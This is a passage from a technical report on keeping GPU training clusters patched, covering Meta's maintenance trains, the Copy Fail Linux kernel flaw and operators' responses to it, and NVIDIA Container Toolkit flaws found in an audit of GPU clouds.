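The other reason to leave a running job alone is that an update may break it, or change its results without anyone noticing for days. Operators can't fully rule this out beforehand because they don't have a spare cluster of the same size to test on. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) describes engineers who have a few hundred GPUs for testing, or only tens, because large jobs occupy the rest. They can test a change quickly on those GPUs, but they learn whether it works at full scale only after deploying it. Lablup, for example, found a storage bottleneck on 60 servers that had not appeared in tests on two to four.

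Wrong numbers are harder to deal with than crashes. In Salpekar and colleagues' list, 37 interruptions came from invalid or silently corrupted numbers, and Meta's engineers needed several hours to several days to trace these to seven faulty servers. One case involved 32 neighbouring values in a model with two trillion. To find such servers, Meta runs an identical piece of training on each one and looks for different results. This test would miss a new driver that gave the same wrong result on every server, so the operator would have to compare results from before and after the update. The test also switches off some of the optimisations used in normal training, so it might miss faults in those.

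Restarting a training job is also risky. On Lablup's cluster, only 13 of the 104 manually started sessions reached training. In one case, after 25 hours of successful training, 30 automatic restarts failed in a row. Lablup attributes most series of failed restarts to software or network problems that another restart could not solve. Larger companies have better automation, as the Llama 3 record shows, but an operator with a healthy job still has some reason to leave it running.

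But updates also fix faults that disrupt training runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open language model, kept losing servers during long jobs until it installed a fix for a Linux kernel fault that calls from the GPU driver could trigger. Another defect, in the driver, flooded some processor cores with interrupts and made performance unpredictable. The team disabled the affected feature at server startup until it could install a corrected driver. An operator might handle a security flaw the same way, with a mitigation first and a patch later.

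The risk depends on the chance that an update damages a run and the time it takes to recover, and none of these companies has published either number. If recovering from a bad update takes five days, a 5% chance of one means an expected loss of six hours, the same as the stop itself. At 20%, the expected loss would be four times as long as the stop. The time a stop takes is a good reason not to stop every week, but it can't explain why an operator would leave a serious flaw open for a month when closing it takes 0.3% of the run. The more likely explanation is that operators fear the job won't run as it did before.

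### Maintenance trains

In June 2024, Meta described on its engineering blog how it maintains its training clusters. It had dozens of them, running thousands of jobs a day for hundreds of teams. Its staff regularly updated 50 different components, and several updates were always in progress. Meta wrote that a smaller operator can often update a whole cluster at once, but that doing so across its own clusters would be risky and impractical.

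Meta takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every update that applies to them, puts them back and moves on to the next group. It calls this process a maintenance train and the share of the cluster that is out at one time the maintenance domain. Everything outside that domain stays available day and night, so teams know how much computing power they can count on. A new update joins the next train, which reaches every server within a guaranteed time that Meta did not publish. Slow updates may take several rounds, and teams have agreements that let their jobs avoid a train where possible. This would presumably also delay security fixes for those jobs.

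Meta updates kernels, firmware and other low-level server components gradually because they can take hours to install or need a reboot (Meta, 2024). During an update, one job runs across servers with different versions, so Meta has to make sure that each new version works together with the one before it. Meta keeps the CUDA libraries and the training program identical on every server of a job. This is easier because they are in the job's container, which restarts quickly.

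A kernel fix arrives server by server, so the last server stays exposed until the maintenance train completes its cycle. A container fix reaches every server in the job at the next restart, and a job on tens of thousands of GPUs restarts several times a day anyway. Once the operator has tested a container fix, it could go in within hours and add almost no downtime.

Some updates have to be coordinated across the whole cluster. Meta's example is a new version of CUDA, which may work only if every server already has a new driver. If the old CUDA version still runs on that driver, the maintenance trains can install the driver first, and the job can switch to the new CUDA at a restart once the last server has the driver. If neither can be updated first because the old and new versions don't work together, the operator has to stop the whole job and change everything at once. Meta has tools for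 these cases, which it says are rare.

OpsPlanner, a scheduling system that handled a million operations a day in 2024, puts overlapping operations into a safe order. It also takes servers out of use and makes sure they have the right updates before they go back. This kind of check would prevent the problem in the invented driver example, where some servers came back from repair with the old driver and kept the flaw open for longer.

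Meta also limits the damage from a bad update. It releases new versions in phases, so that only well-tested ones reach the whole fleet. The system withdraws an update that keeps failing, and trains stop automatically when too few spare servers remain. These precautions protect training runs but can also delay a security fix, since a train that stops early leaves the rest of the cluster unpatched. Meta can send an emergency train in urgent cases, but it has not published how fast these trains are or how often it has used them.

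According to the abstract of a Meta talk for @Scale, an engineering conference, the company later had nearly a hundred AI clusters and worked with NVIDIA on thorough health checks for GPU servers so that it could install critical upgrades continuously. Automatic checks let a maintenance train move faster because the operator finds a bad update on the first group of servers instead of the tenth.

### How large a domain should be

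Meta wrote that it chose the size of its maintenance domains with its AI teams, weighing the capacity held in reserve against the number of interruptions. A small domain leaves more servers working, but the maintenance train then needs more stops to cover the cluster, and each stop interrupts the job. The following calculation illustrates that trade-off but is not Meta's formula.

Let *d* be the share of the cluster out of service, *T* the time the train needs to go round once, and *s* the cost of one restart, all in hours of the whole cluster. During one round, the missing share costs dT. The train makes 1/d stops, and at each stop the job restarts once, as the updated servers replace the next ones to leave. So

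loss per round = dT + s / d

The first term grows with d and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at d = √(s/T), which gives a loss of 2√(sT). With a restart that takes 15 minutes and a round of 30 days (s = 0.25 hours, T = 720 hours), the best domain size is about 1.9% of the cluster and the loss is about 27 hours, or 3.7% of capacity. On a cluster of 12,500 servers, about 230 would be out of service at a time, for 13 hours each, and the job would restart a little under twice a day.

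The loss would rise to 7.4% with a domain of 0.5%, nearly all of it from restarts, and to 10.3% with a domain of 10%, nearly all of it from missing servers. Domain size makes little difference between 1% and 3%.

The length of the round matters more for security, because a server near the end of the line waits almost the whole round for its fix. Shorter rounds cost more, even with the best domain size for each:

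| Length of a round | Best domain | Time each server is out | Share of capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.9% | 13 hours | 3.7% |
| 14 days | 2.7% | 9 hours | 5.5% |
| 7 days | 3.9% | 6.5 hours | 7.7% |
| 1 day | 10.2% | 2.4 hours | 20% |

The share of capacity lost is 2√(s/T), so it depends only on the ratio of the time lost per restart, s, to the length of the round, T. An operator who cuts the time lost per restart from 15 minutes to 3 can shorten the round from 30 days to 6 without losing any more capacity. Companies work on faster restarts to get more training out of their GPUs, and this work also reduces the capacity they lose when they install security fixes quickly.

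The calculation is probably too pessimistic about the reserve because it treats the missing share as pure loss, while an operator needs spare servers for hardware failures anyway. Meta wrote in another post in June 2024 that the number of failures grows with cluster size, and that a job spanning the cluster can restart quickly only if enough spare capacity is available. Servers that finish their updates early could serve as those spares.

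### Stopping everything at once

Unlike Meta, Google Cloud advises customers with a training job to stop the job and update every server in parallel. This works out better for a company with a single large job. If updating a server takes six hours, a full stop loses 6.25 hours, including the 15 minutes lost to one restart in the example. Once in 30 days, that is 0.9% of capacity, compared with 3.7% for the train. A company that stopped everything once a week would also lose 3.7%, but its servers would wait at most seven days for a released fix instead of 30.

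Meta runs thousands of jobs, including some that have to stay online, so it can't ask all the teams to stop at once. Updating one domain at a time also limits a bad update to perhaps 2% of the servers at first. In a parallel update, the operator discovers a fault when the whole job fails to start. Google Cloud's method is also more disruptive on a large cluster than it sounds, because Google Cloud tells customers to delete and recreate the servers with the new version when a group has more than 100 of them in one zone.

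A middle option is to install updates whenever a job ends. On the research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe, a job can run for at most seven days, so every server becomes free at least once a week. Meta already uses these gaps for repairs. It removes a server with a serious fault at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere, but waits for the current job to finish before removing a server with a milder problem. Handling security flaws the same way would fix the serious ones immediately and the others within a week. Lablup's cluster had no such limit, but its longest session lasted 9.3 days, so an operator there could also have installed updates between sessions without waiting long.

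### Changes since 2024

Meta's scheduling of upgrades has improved, at least for its data centres as a whole. Ding and colleagues found that the time slots Meta set aside for upgrades were only 20% to 40% full, because the scheduler allowed for the worst-case length of every upgrade. They built a system that predicts how long each upgrade will take, erring slightly on the long side. Servers under the new system completed 41% more upgrades, and the share of upgrades that did not finish in their slot fell from 6.6% to 2.8%.

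Even a few of those unfinished upgrades prolong remediation latency, which ends only when the last machine is safe. Suppose a fix has to reach 12,500 servers, and every failed upgrade waits for the next 30-day round. At a failure rate of 6.6%, 825 servers are still exposed after the first round, about 55 after the second and 4 after the third. At 2.8%, 350 are exposed after the first round, 10 after the second and most likely none after the third. In practice, if a server misses its slot, Meta sends it for repair, which may be quicker or slower than waiting. The order of upgrades depends mainly on how long ago a server last had that type of upgrade and on which upgrades need others first. A security fix moves up if an operator or a service owner marks it as critical.

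For a single large run, the more important change may be the division into replicas. Salpekar and colleagues designed it for hardware failures and don't discuss updates, but an operator could deliberately take replicas out one at a time to update them. With 20 replicas and two hours of work on each, updating the whole cluster would take 40 hours. Each replica is 5% of the cluster, so the missing capacity would equal two hours of the whole cluster's time, and 20 rejoins at three minutes each would add another hour. The total is about 0.14% of a 90-day run, half the loss from the six-hour stop, and the job would never stop completely. But the replicas would run different versions of the kernel or driver for almost two days, and nobody has reported trying this. The evidence that such restarts don't harm the model comes from experiments on only 256 GPUs, which showed no significant effect on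 quality but somewhat more variation during training.

Other designs let a job that loses servers keep running on the rest. *FailBench* (October 2026) found no earlier study that compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures, and proposed a test that combines eight of them with seven ways of dividing up the training. Until such results exist, an operator has little evidence for choosing one method over another.

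Testing has become somewhat easier as well. Meta built a tool that simulates a job on 100,000 GPUs using ordinary processors, which are much easier to get. In the simulation, one part of the replica system took nine seconds to agree on which replicas were healthy, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The real cluster later showed the same delay. But the tool replaces the GPU code with stand-ins, so engineers can't use it to check whether a new GPU driver is safe. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* proposes simulating large training jobs on a small number of real GPUs, which could help with drivers too.

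*TrainMover* (2024), which presents a system for keeping jobs running through interruptions, lists urgent security patches among the reasons training hardware needs frequent maintenance. But none of the companies in this section has published how long such a patch took to reach its last server. An operator who can't wait for the next scheduled update or the next stop can sometimes block a flaw without a reboot. For example, operators could block Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, by switching off one kernel module before a patch existed.

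## Copy Fail: switching off a kernel module before a patch existed

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Almost every major Linux distribution released since 2017 had the flaw, which was in algif_aead, a kernel module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions. A module is a part of the kernel that an operator can usually load or unload while the machine runs. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw with help from an AI tool, Xint Code.

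An attacker could use the flaw only if they could already run a program on the machine, so it mattered little on a laptop with one user. But GPU servers often run many people's programs in containers that share the server's kernel. Together AI, which rents out GPUs and runs models for customers, explains in *From 732 bytes to nowhere* (2026) that an attacker who got into one container could take over the whole server and tamper with other customers' programs. The attacker could then more easily reach the attached storage and the systems that manage the cluster. Virtual machines limit the damage because each has its own kernel, and the CERT Coordination Center notes that Copy Fail doesn't let an attacker escape from one.

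A leading developer's own cluster has no outside customers, but it runs code from many employees and many downloaded packages. A malicious package in one container could have used Copy Fail to take over the server and any part of the model in its memory.

### Six weeks from report to patched kernels

When Theori published the flaw, the kernel's source code had contained a fix for four weeks, but most operators lacked a patched kernel from their distribution, the organisation that packages Linux for them. Most of the dates below come from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). The dates for SUSE come from its *Security update for the Linux Kernel* (2026), and those for Debian come from Hutchings's *linux security update* (2026).

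| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori privately reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers | 0 |
| 25 March | Theori and the maintainers propose and review patches | 2 |
| 1 April | The maintainers add the fix to the main version of the kernel | 9 |
| 22 April | The kernel project publishes the CVE without a severity score; Red Hat learns of the flaw and rates it moderate | 30 |
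| 25 April | The kernel project scores it 7.8 out of 10 | 33 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw and a working attack program; Ubuntu releases a mitigation | 37 |
| 1 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 39 |
| 2 May | SUSE and Debian release patched kernels for some of their versions | 40 |
| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first patched kernel, for version 9 of its system | 42 |

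Red Hat released fixes for its other versions over the next days, finishing by 13 May, according to Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). Ubuntu's patch date is less clear. Tux Machines' *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others* (2026) appeared on 3 May, but "patched" may refer partly to the mitigation.

The fix took two days to write and nine to reach the main kernel. Red Hat's customers waited another 33 days. Distributions mostly ship older versions of the kernel, so somebody has to adapt each fix to them, and nobody treated this one as urgent. Theori had included a working attack in its report to the maintainers, but the kernel project doesn't pass such details on to distributions and keeps its descriptions of changes short. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, complained that distributions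 would have been better prepared if the kernel's CVE team had included more context. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, had replied to similar criticism that the team could not have known an attack program was about to be released, because nobody is required to tell it. An embargo that included the distributions would have solved both problems.

Red Hat released its first patched kernel only five days after the attack program came out. Copy Fail therefore partly supports Sistany's argument that writing the patch is rarely the slow part of a repair. But he thinks the delay comes from testing, adapting and releasing the patch, and in this case much of it seems to have come before anyone at the distributions knew the fix was urgent.

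On the day Copy Fail was disclosed, somebody added it to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for breaking into computers. CISA confirmed that attackers had used the flaw and gave US federal agencies until 15 May to deal with it, but didn't describe the attacks. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026), Microsoft had mostly seen attackers testing. There is little evidence of how much harm they did.

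### Together AI's response

Together AI published its account on 30 April, the day after disclosure. Its production servers didn't use algif_aead for training or for answering users' requests, so its engineers could remove the module without breaking anything there. They unloaded it from the running kernel on every server, which took effect immediately without a reboot. They also moved the module's file out of the folder where the system looks for modules, so it couldn't be loaded again automatically, even after a reboot into the same vulnerable kernel.

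The company finished this within hours. Its remediation latency ended then, four days before Red Hat released any patched kernel.

Together AI then changed its server management software to count a server as healthy only once the module is unloaded and its file is out of the way. Like Meta's OpsPlanner, the software catches servers that come back from repair unprotected. The company also set up alerts for any program that tried to use the encryption feature on servers where none should.

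Together AI planned to roll out the patched kernels much more slowly. Once the distributions had released them, it would install them on test clusters that resemble its busiest production clusters, and check speed, stability and whether the GPU drivers still worked under real training and inference loads. It would then update production one region at a time, beginning with the clusters that fewer customers share. A faulty kernel would then affect fewer customers, but the most heavily shared clusters, where Copy Fail was most dangerous, would depend on the mitigation for longest. That order seems reasonable, provided the mitigation worked everywhere. Together AI gave no dates for the rollout.

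### How other operators responded

Other GPU clouds left much of the mitigation to their customers. On 30 April, Hyperstack's *Security advisory* (2026) told customers to switch off the module on every virtual machine and promised updated system images later. Nebius' *Copy-fail vulnerability requires immediate mitigation on Nebius instances* announced that new virtual machines would come with the mitigation. Nebius had also applied it to two managed services, Managed Soperator and Soperator Pro. Customers had to recreate any other existing machines, including those in Managed Kubernetes clusters, or switch off the module on them.

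In its 13 May bulletin, *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it expected training jobs on its SageMaker service to start with a patched kernel from 15 May, 16 days after disclosure. Customers of HyperPod, its service for long training runs on many servers, would be able to patch from the same date but had to install the update themselves. By then researchers had found a related group of flaws, DirtyFrag, and AWS planned to release the HyperPod update for those on 20 May. A customer who stopped a run to patch it on 15 May would therefore have had a reason to stop it again five days later.

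University computing centres were most at risk from an attacker with an ordinary account, because hundreds of researchers have accounts on the same machines. EPFL's *Security Incident* (2026) announced on 30 April that the Swiss university had closed its login servers and was letting running jobs continue while it waited for patches. This kept new people out but could not stop a malicious program that was already running. Norway's national research clusters restricted access that morning and were back in production with a fix by the evening, according to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026). Penn State rebooted its whole cluster the same day, which killed every running job. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) explains that staff could not unload the vulnerable code because it was built into the kernel.

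### When a mitigation can be this quick

Together AI could act within hours because nothing on its servers needed the feature, the feature could be removed separately from the rest of the kernel, and one company controlled all the servers. When any of these conditions is missing, a mitigation takes longer or causes more disruption.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had software that used the kernel's encryption functions. Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, describe how the company assessed its fleet and tried to remove the module, but undid the change after finding in a test data centre that its software depended on it. Its engineers then spent the night writing a small program that runs inside the kernel and lets only approved software use these functions, and tested it the next morning. Before switching it on, they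 spent a few hours measuring which programs used the functions across hundreds of thousands of servers, and found only one legitimate user. The block was in place about a day after disclosure. An operator who already knew which kernel features its software used could have skipped the failed removal and the hours of measurement.

Some later flaws were in features that a GPU cluster needs much more than the module switched off for Copy Fail. For CVE-2026-46333, another kernel flaw, Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) installed a mitigation that interfered with debuggers and NVIDIA's GPU performance tools. It also blocked a shortcut used inside a server by MPI, the standard software for exchanging data between parts of a large calculation. NSCC's *MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* says that jobs would fail or hang without a change, so the centre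 turned the shortcut off by default, which probably made jobs somewhat slower.

In October 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw in the kernel's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic (*Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat*). Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fixes at the time. No cluster can switch off TCP, but Anthropic demonstrated its attack on servers using Multipath TCP, an optional extension. Switching off the extension might have protected a cluster, but only if attackers had no other way to reach the flaw.

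The feature also has to be separate from the rest of the kernel. Red Hat builds algif_aead into its kernel instead of shipping it as a loadable module, so its customers had to add a setting that blocks the code at startup and then reboot. Together AI closed the flaw without interrupting anyone, but Penn State lost all its running jobs. Operators probably never considered how a distribution packaged this module when they chose it. Sometimes there is no mitigation. In September 2026 CISA warned of three Linux kernel flaws, and *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) noted mitigations for only two of them.

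Where customers manage their own machines, the cloud company can publish instructions but can't ensure that customers follow them. The University of Tartu's computing centre in Estonia mitigated Copy Fail on its own services within about seven hours, according to UT HPC Center's *UTHPC incident*, but people who managed virtual machines in its cloud still had to secure those machines themselves. A developer that runs its own bare-metal cluster is better placed because its staff can change every server, provided they have a complete list.

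In *killswitch* (2026), Sasha Levin, an NVIDIA engineer who helps maintain the long-term versions of the kernel, proposes a feature that would let an administrator block every call to a chosen kernel function without a reboot. Penn State could have used this on Copy Fail even though the flawed code was built into its kernel. Levin argues that for most users, losing a rarely used feature for a day does much less harm than running a kernel with a known flaw. The operator would have to reapply the block each time a server restarted with the old kernel, though. It also wouldn't help with flaws in TCP or any other function that the cluster can't do without.

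### Changing a kernel while it runs

Kernel live patching can remove a flaw without a reboot. The operator loads a corrected version of the faulty function into memory, and the kernel redirects calls to it while programs keep running. Red Hat Developer's *Staying ahead of artificial intelligence threats* (2025) recommends the method for critical servers because operators need fewer maintenance windows and don't have to move work off a server first. For a lockstep training job, it would avoid the restart that makes an ordinary kernel update disruptive.

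For Copy Fail, live patches came later than ordinary ones. SUSE released its first patched kernel on 2 May. It released a live patch for one version of its system on 5 May and for another on 11 May, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050597* and *SB2026051191* (both 2026). Someone has to build and test a live patch for each exact kernel version in use. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:16209* (2026), for example, provides a live patch for a single build of the kernel in version 9.0 of its system. This makes live patching harder for GPU clusters, which often run unusual kernels. Red Hat makes a special build for NVIDIA hardware and had to release even the ordinary fix for it separately, according to Tenable's *RHEL 10: kernel update* (2026). A developer that builds its own kernel would also have to make its own live patches.

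Live patching also leaves out several layers of the cluster:

- Firmware runs on separate processors in network cards, GPUs and management controllers, so changing the kernel doesn't change it.
- The live patches that distributions publish are for their own kernels. They don't replace NVIDIA's GPU driver or the CUDA libraries.
- A large change to the kernel may alter how it arranges data in memory. Code that is already running has stored its data in the old arrangement, and new code that expects a different one could crash the machine or corrupt the data. Developers can sometimes work around this, but the more a fix changes, the harder it becomes.

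Copy Fail was an easy case because the fix mostly undid an optimisation from 2017. The next serious flaw may need a larger fix. Even with a live patch, a server eventually has to reboot into a newer kernel, because distributions support each kernel version for a limited time.

### The patch an operator still owes

A mitigation blocks one flaw, and many appeared in the spring and summer of 2026. AWS's bulletin of 13 May already covered DirtyFrag and Fragnesia, which are in parts of the kernel unrelated to algif_aead. By 11 July, Ubuntu's security team had published notices about PinTheft, pedit COW, DirtyClone and Januscape. With Copy Fail, that makes seven named flaws or groups of flaws in under eleven weeks, all of which let an ordinary user gain more control of a machine than they should have. An operator who relied on mitigations alone would have had to find one for each flaw, check what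 it broke and make sure it stayed in place on every server. Rebooting into a current kernel removes all the flaws fixed up to that date.

Mitigations can also lapse unnoticed. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, announced that Ubuntu would withdraw its mitigation now that patched kernels were available. Ubuntu can install updates automatically within a day, but a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot. A GPU server in the middle of a long training run could therefore have installed both the patched kernel and the update removing the mitigation while still running the vulnerable kernel. Stanescu asked users to reboot, but operators are most reluctant to do that during a long run. Together AI avoided this problem with its own block on the module, which it planned to keep even after patching, wherever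 nothing needed the feature.

Techzine's *Linux kernel kill switch proposal sparks fierce debate* reports that critics of Levin's proposal worry people will rely on easy mitigations and delay real patches. Cloudflare deliberately accepted such a delay. With its block nearly ready, the company decided not to speed up its move to a newer kernel line and to install the patched kernel through its usual reboot system, which takes four weeks to reach every server. It resumed those reboots on 4 May, so the last servers would have received the patched kernel around 1 June, two months after the fix entered the main kernel.

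That was probably the right decision for Cloudflare, since its block covered the servers that were still waiting. It would be a worse decision for an operator whose mitigation missed some of its servers, or who had no date for the next reboot. A monthly stop disrupts little enough work that an operator could switch off features within hours and still install a current kernel every month. Even so, a later kernel flaw stayed open on OpenAI's research cluster.

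## NVIDIA's container toolkit: a released fix and the clouds that had not installed it

Operators had to improvise against Copy Fail because their distributions had no patched kernel yet. By contrast, NVIDIA released a fix in mid-2025 for a critical flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. Operators can install the fix without a reboot, but several companies that rent out GPUs still hadn't done so in the spring and summer of 2026.

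### Why a flaw in the toolkit exposes the whole server

A container normally can't use the GPUs of the server it runs on, called the host. Each time a container starts, the toolkit makes the GPUs and the driver's libraries available inside it. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the toolkit does this on the host, with the host's privileges, before the restrictions that normally confine a container take effect. While doing it, the toolkit handles files from the container's image, the package from which the container starts. Whoever built that image may be able to trick the toolkit into giving the container control of the host.

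On a server shared by several customers, that person could then read or change the other customers' data and models. Wiz found that an attacker could have used the flaw it discovered in 2024 at several cloud companies, and at some of them could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly. Wiz therefore recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine.

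As with Copy Fail, a developer with a cluster to itself is still at risk, in this case from container images that other people built. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attack can work even if the server can't be reached from the internet. An attacker could put a malicious image in a store that the developer's engineers use, or persuade one of them to run it. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet is therefore only a partial defence.

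### Three flaws in less than a year

NVIDIA disclosed three flaws of this kind between September 2024 and July 2025. TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws* gives the date of the first report to NVIDIA. UH West Oahu's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* and UCSF's *Vulnerability in Nvidia NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2025) give the dates of the first two bulletins, and Wiz gives the dates for the flaw reported in May 2025.

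| Date | Event | Days since the report to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Wiz reports CVE-2024-0132 | 0 |
| 25 September 2024 | NVIDIA publishes a bulletin; version 1.16.2 has the fix | 24 |
| 11 February 2025 | NVIDIA publishes CVE-2025-23359, the part of the flaw that the fix had missed; version 1.17.4 closes it | 163 |
| 17 May 2025 | Wiz reports CVE-2025-23266 | 0 |
| By 16 June 2025 | Version 1.17.8, which has the fix, is available | 30 at most |
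| 15 July 2025 | NVIDIA publishes a bulletin | 59 |
| April to July 2026 | Auditors still find CVE-2025-23266 at several GPU clouds | 319 or more |

NVIDIA took 24 days to release a fix for CVE-2024-0132, which CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) scored at 9.0 out of 10. Trend Micro researchers reviewed the patch and found that it was incomplete (*Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*), as did NVIDIA's own security team. Wiz held back the technical details until version 1.17.4 was ready. Even if an operator installed the September fix on every server within a day, its servers stayed exposed for another 139 days.

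Version 1.17.4 fixed the flaw by no longer automatically putting in place the compatibility libraries that containers often carry, which let a newer version of CUDA run on an older GPU driver. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a copy of the public record for the flaw, includes NVIDIA's warning that the fix changes this default. Six days after the bulletin, according to AWS's *Release Notes Archive*, Amazon's cloud division moved one of its ready-made machine images to 1.17.4 and told customers to change a setting so that their containers would still find the libraries. An operator who installed the update without reading about the change could have ended up with containers that no longer worked with the driver. Turning the old behaviour back on would have reopened the flaw, as Trend Micro points out.

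NVIDIA restored the convenience in version 1.17.5, using a new helper program that runs as each container starts. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record the change, and Wiz identifies the helper as the source of CVE-2025-23266. In the toolkit's ordinary mode, only versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 had this flaw. Earlier versions had it only in an alternative mode, CDI. An operator in the ordinary mode who installed every release promptly was therefore exposed to CVE-2025-23266, while one who stopped updating at 1.17.4 was not. Stopping at 1.17.3 would have left CVE-2025-23359 open instead, and operators could not have known in advance which release to stop at.

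Operators also had reasons to delay installing the next releases. Version 1.17.7 caused failures on some clusters that use the Slurm scheduler with Enroot, a tool for running containers. NVIDIA advised anyone affected to stay on 1.17.6 until the following release, although both versions had the security flaw CVE-2025-23266. Version 1.17.8 fixed the Slurm problem and the flaw, but NVIDIA described it in the release notes as a bugfix release and didn't mention security.

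### Waiting for NVIDIA

The fixed version was public about a month before NVIDIA disclosed the flaw. Zero Downtime's *chore(deps): update dependency nvidia/nvidia-container-toolkit to v1.17.8* (2025) shows a code project moving to version 1.17.8 on 16 June 2025, 29 days before NVIDIA's bulletin. Until then, operators who chose updates by reading the release notes had no security reason to install this one. An attacker could compare the old and new public source code and possibly work out what NVIDIA had fixed.

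How long NVIDIA took to write the fix is harder to determine because sources date the report differently. Wiz says it reported the flaw on 17 May at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to 5 June and its own notice to 21 July. The notice's dates give a vendor stage of 46 days, but the fix was available 11 days after 5 June, or 30 days after 17 May. Mosk's estimate of 109 days for large software makers relies on the same kind of record, so it may be too long for makers that release a fix quietly before they announce it.

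Only NVIDIA can release an official fix. An operator could write its own from the public source, but even NVIDIA's engineers, who know the code best, left part of CVE-2024-0132 open in their first fix. Operators also depend on NVIDIA to announce which releases matter. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the toolkit bulletin among several that NVIDIA issued in July 2025, including one for the software that drives its network cards. An operator who learns of flaws only from these bulletins can't start patching until NVIDIA publishes them.

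Summaries of a bulletin can also disagree. The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's software for installing the driver and the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. AhnLab lists its version 25.3.1 as fixed, while Wiz lists that version as affected but gives a workaround only for earlier ones. A cluster operator would have had to check which version of the toolkit was on its servers.

NVIDIA's embargo programme warns its members about flaws before publication, which can help them install fixes sooner. If a GPU cloud had known on 16 June what version 1.17.8 fixed, it could have tested the release for two weeks, installed it over the next two, and had no exposed servers on 15 July. A cloud outside the programme would have started testing on 15 July, unless it had already installed the release for other reasons.

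Nanos and colleagues report that people they know on security teams share Torvalds's doubts about keeping AI-found flaws secret, and think access to a good model is worth more than membership. The history of CVE-2024-0132 partly supports them, even though it did not involve AI. Wiz kept the details private for months to protect cloud companies, but Trend Micro found the remaining gap by studying the patch. A long embargo makes such discoveries more likely. Nanos and colleagues complain that AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, recently held one researcher to a 124-day embargo, when 90 days is standard.

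The Zero Downtime project got the fix early without being in any programme, apparently because a tool proposed the update automatically. Other operators could automate their updates too, but doing so would also have given them the flaw in 1.17.5 and the Slurm failures in 1.17.7 as soon as NVIDIA released those versions. Automatic updates work better with a short test on a few servers first, which could have caught the Slurm failures but probably not the flaw.

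Operators could act within hours of the bulletin, because NVIDIA's mitigation was a setting that turned off the new helper. Clusters that didn't need the compatibility libraries lost no functionality. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), a notice for Amazon's version of Linux, followed on 17 July, two days after the bulletin. The corresponding notice for CVE-2025-23359, AWS's *ALASNVIDIA-2025-002* (2025), came 23 days after NVIDIA's bulletin on that flaw, although the system release it lists for users to install is dated 18 February, a week after the bulletin.

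On 17 July, EGI, Europe's federation of research computing centres, published *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), which required every site to patch the toolkit, apply the mitigation or remove the software by the start of 24 July. Sites that did none of these risked suspension. EGI didn't publish how many met the deadline, but it evidently thought a week was enough for independent centres with small staffs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, the US agency CISA knew of no attacks using it on 18 July.

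### An audit of 25 GPU clouds

Nanos and colleagues looked for this flaw and others between April and July 2026, while testing GPU clouds for ClusterMAX. This rating, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, sorts providers into levels such as Gold and Bronze. Twenty-five providers gave the team 32 clusters for extensive testing.

The auditors compared each cluster's software versions with the lowest versions that had no published flaws, and checked whether its settings kept customers apart. They update their list of minimum versions daily from the makers' bulletins, and anyone can run the same check on their own servers with a free tool. When a flaw seemed serious, they sometimes built a harmless demonstration to prove it. They also interviewed providers and customers about things customers can't see from inside a cluster, such as how the provider manages firmware. They looked only for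 published flaws and configuration mistakes, and some of the flaws had been public for more than three years.

The auditors' test for CVE-2025-23266 succeeded at multiple providers. In those cases the container ran inside a virtual machine, so the test gained control of that machine but not of the physical server, and the auditors didn't try to go further. The virtual machine therefore limited the damage a missing update could do, serving as the second barrier Wiz had recommended.

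By April 2026 the bulletin had been public for at least 260 days. Some of the causes of delay described earlier don't apply here, because the toolkit needs no reboot and the auditors were renting machines for a test, not a long training run. The old version must have come from the provider's image or installation process for new machines, or from machines it had passed on without reinstalling them. Only a handful of the providers had an automated way to follow security bulletins, and most of the rest updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

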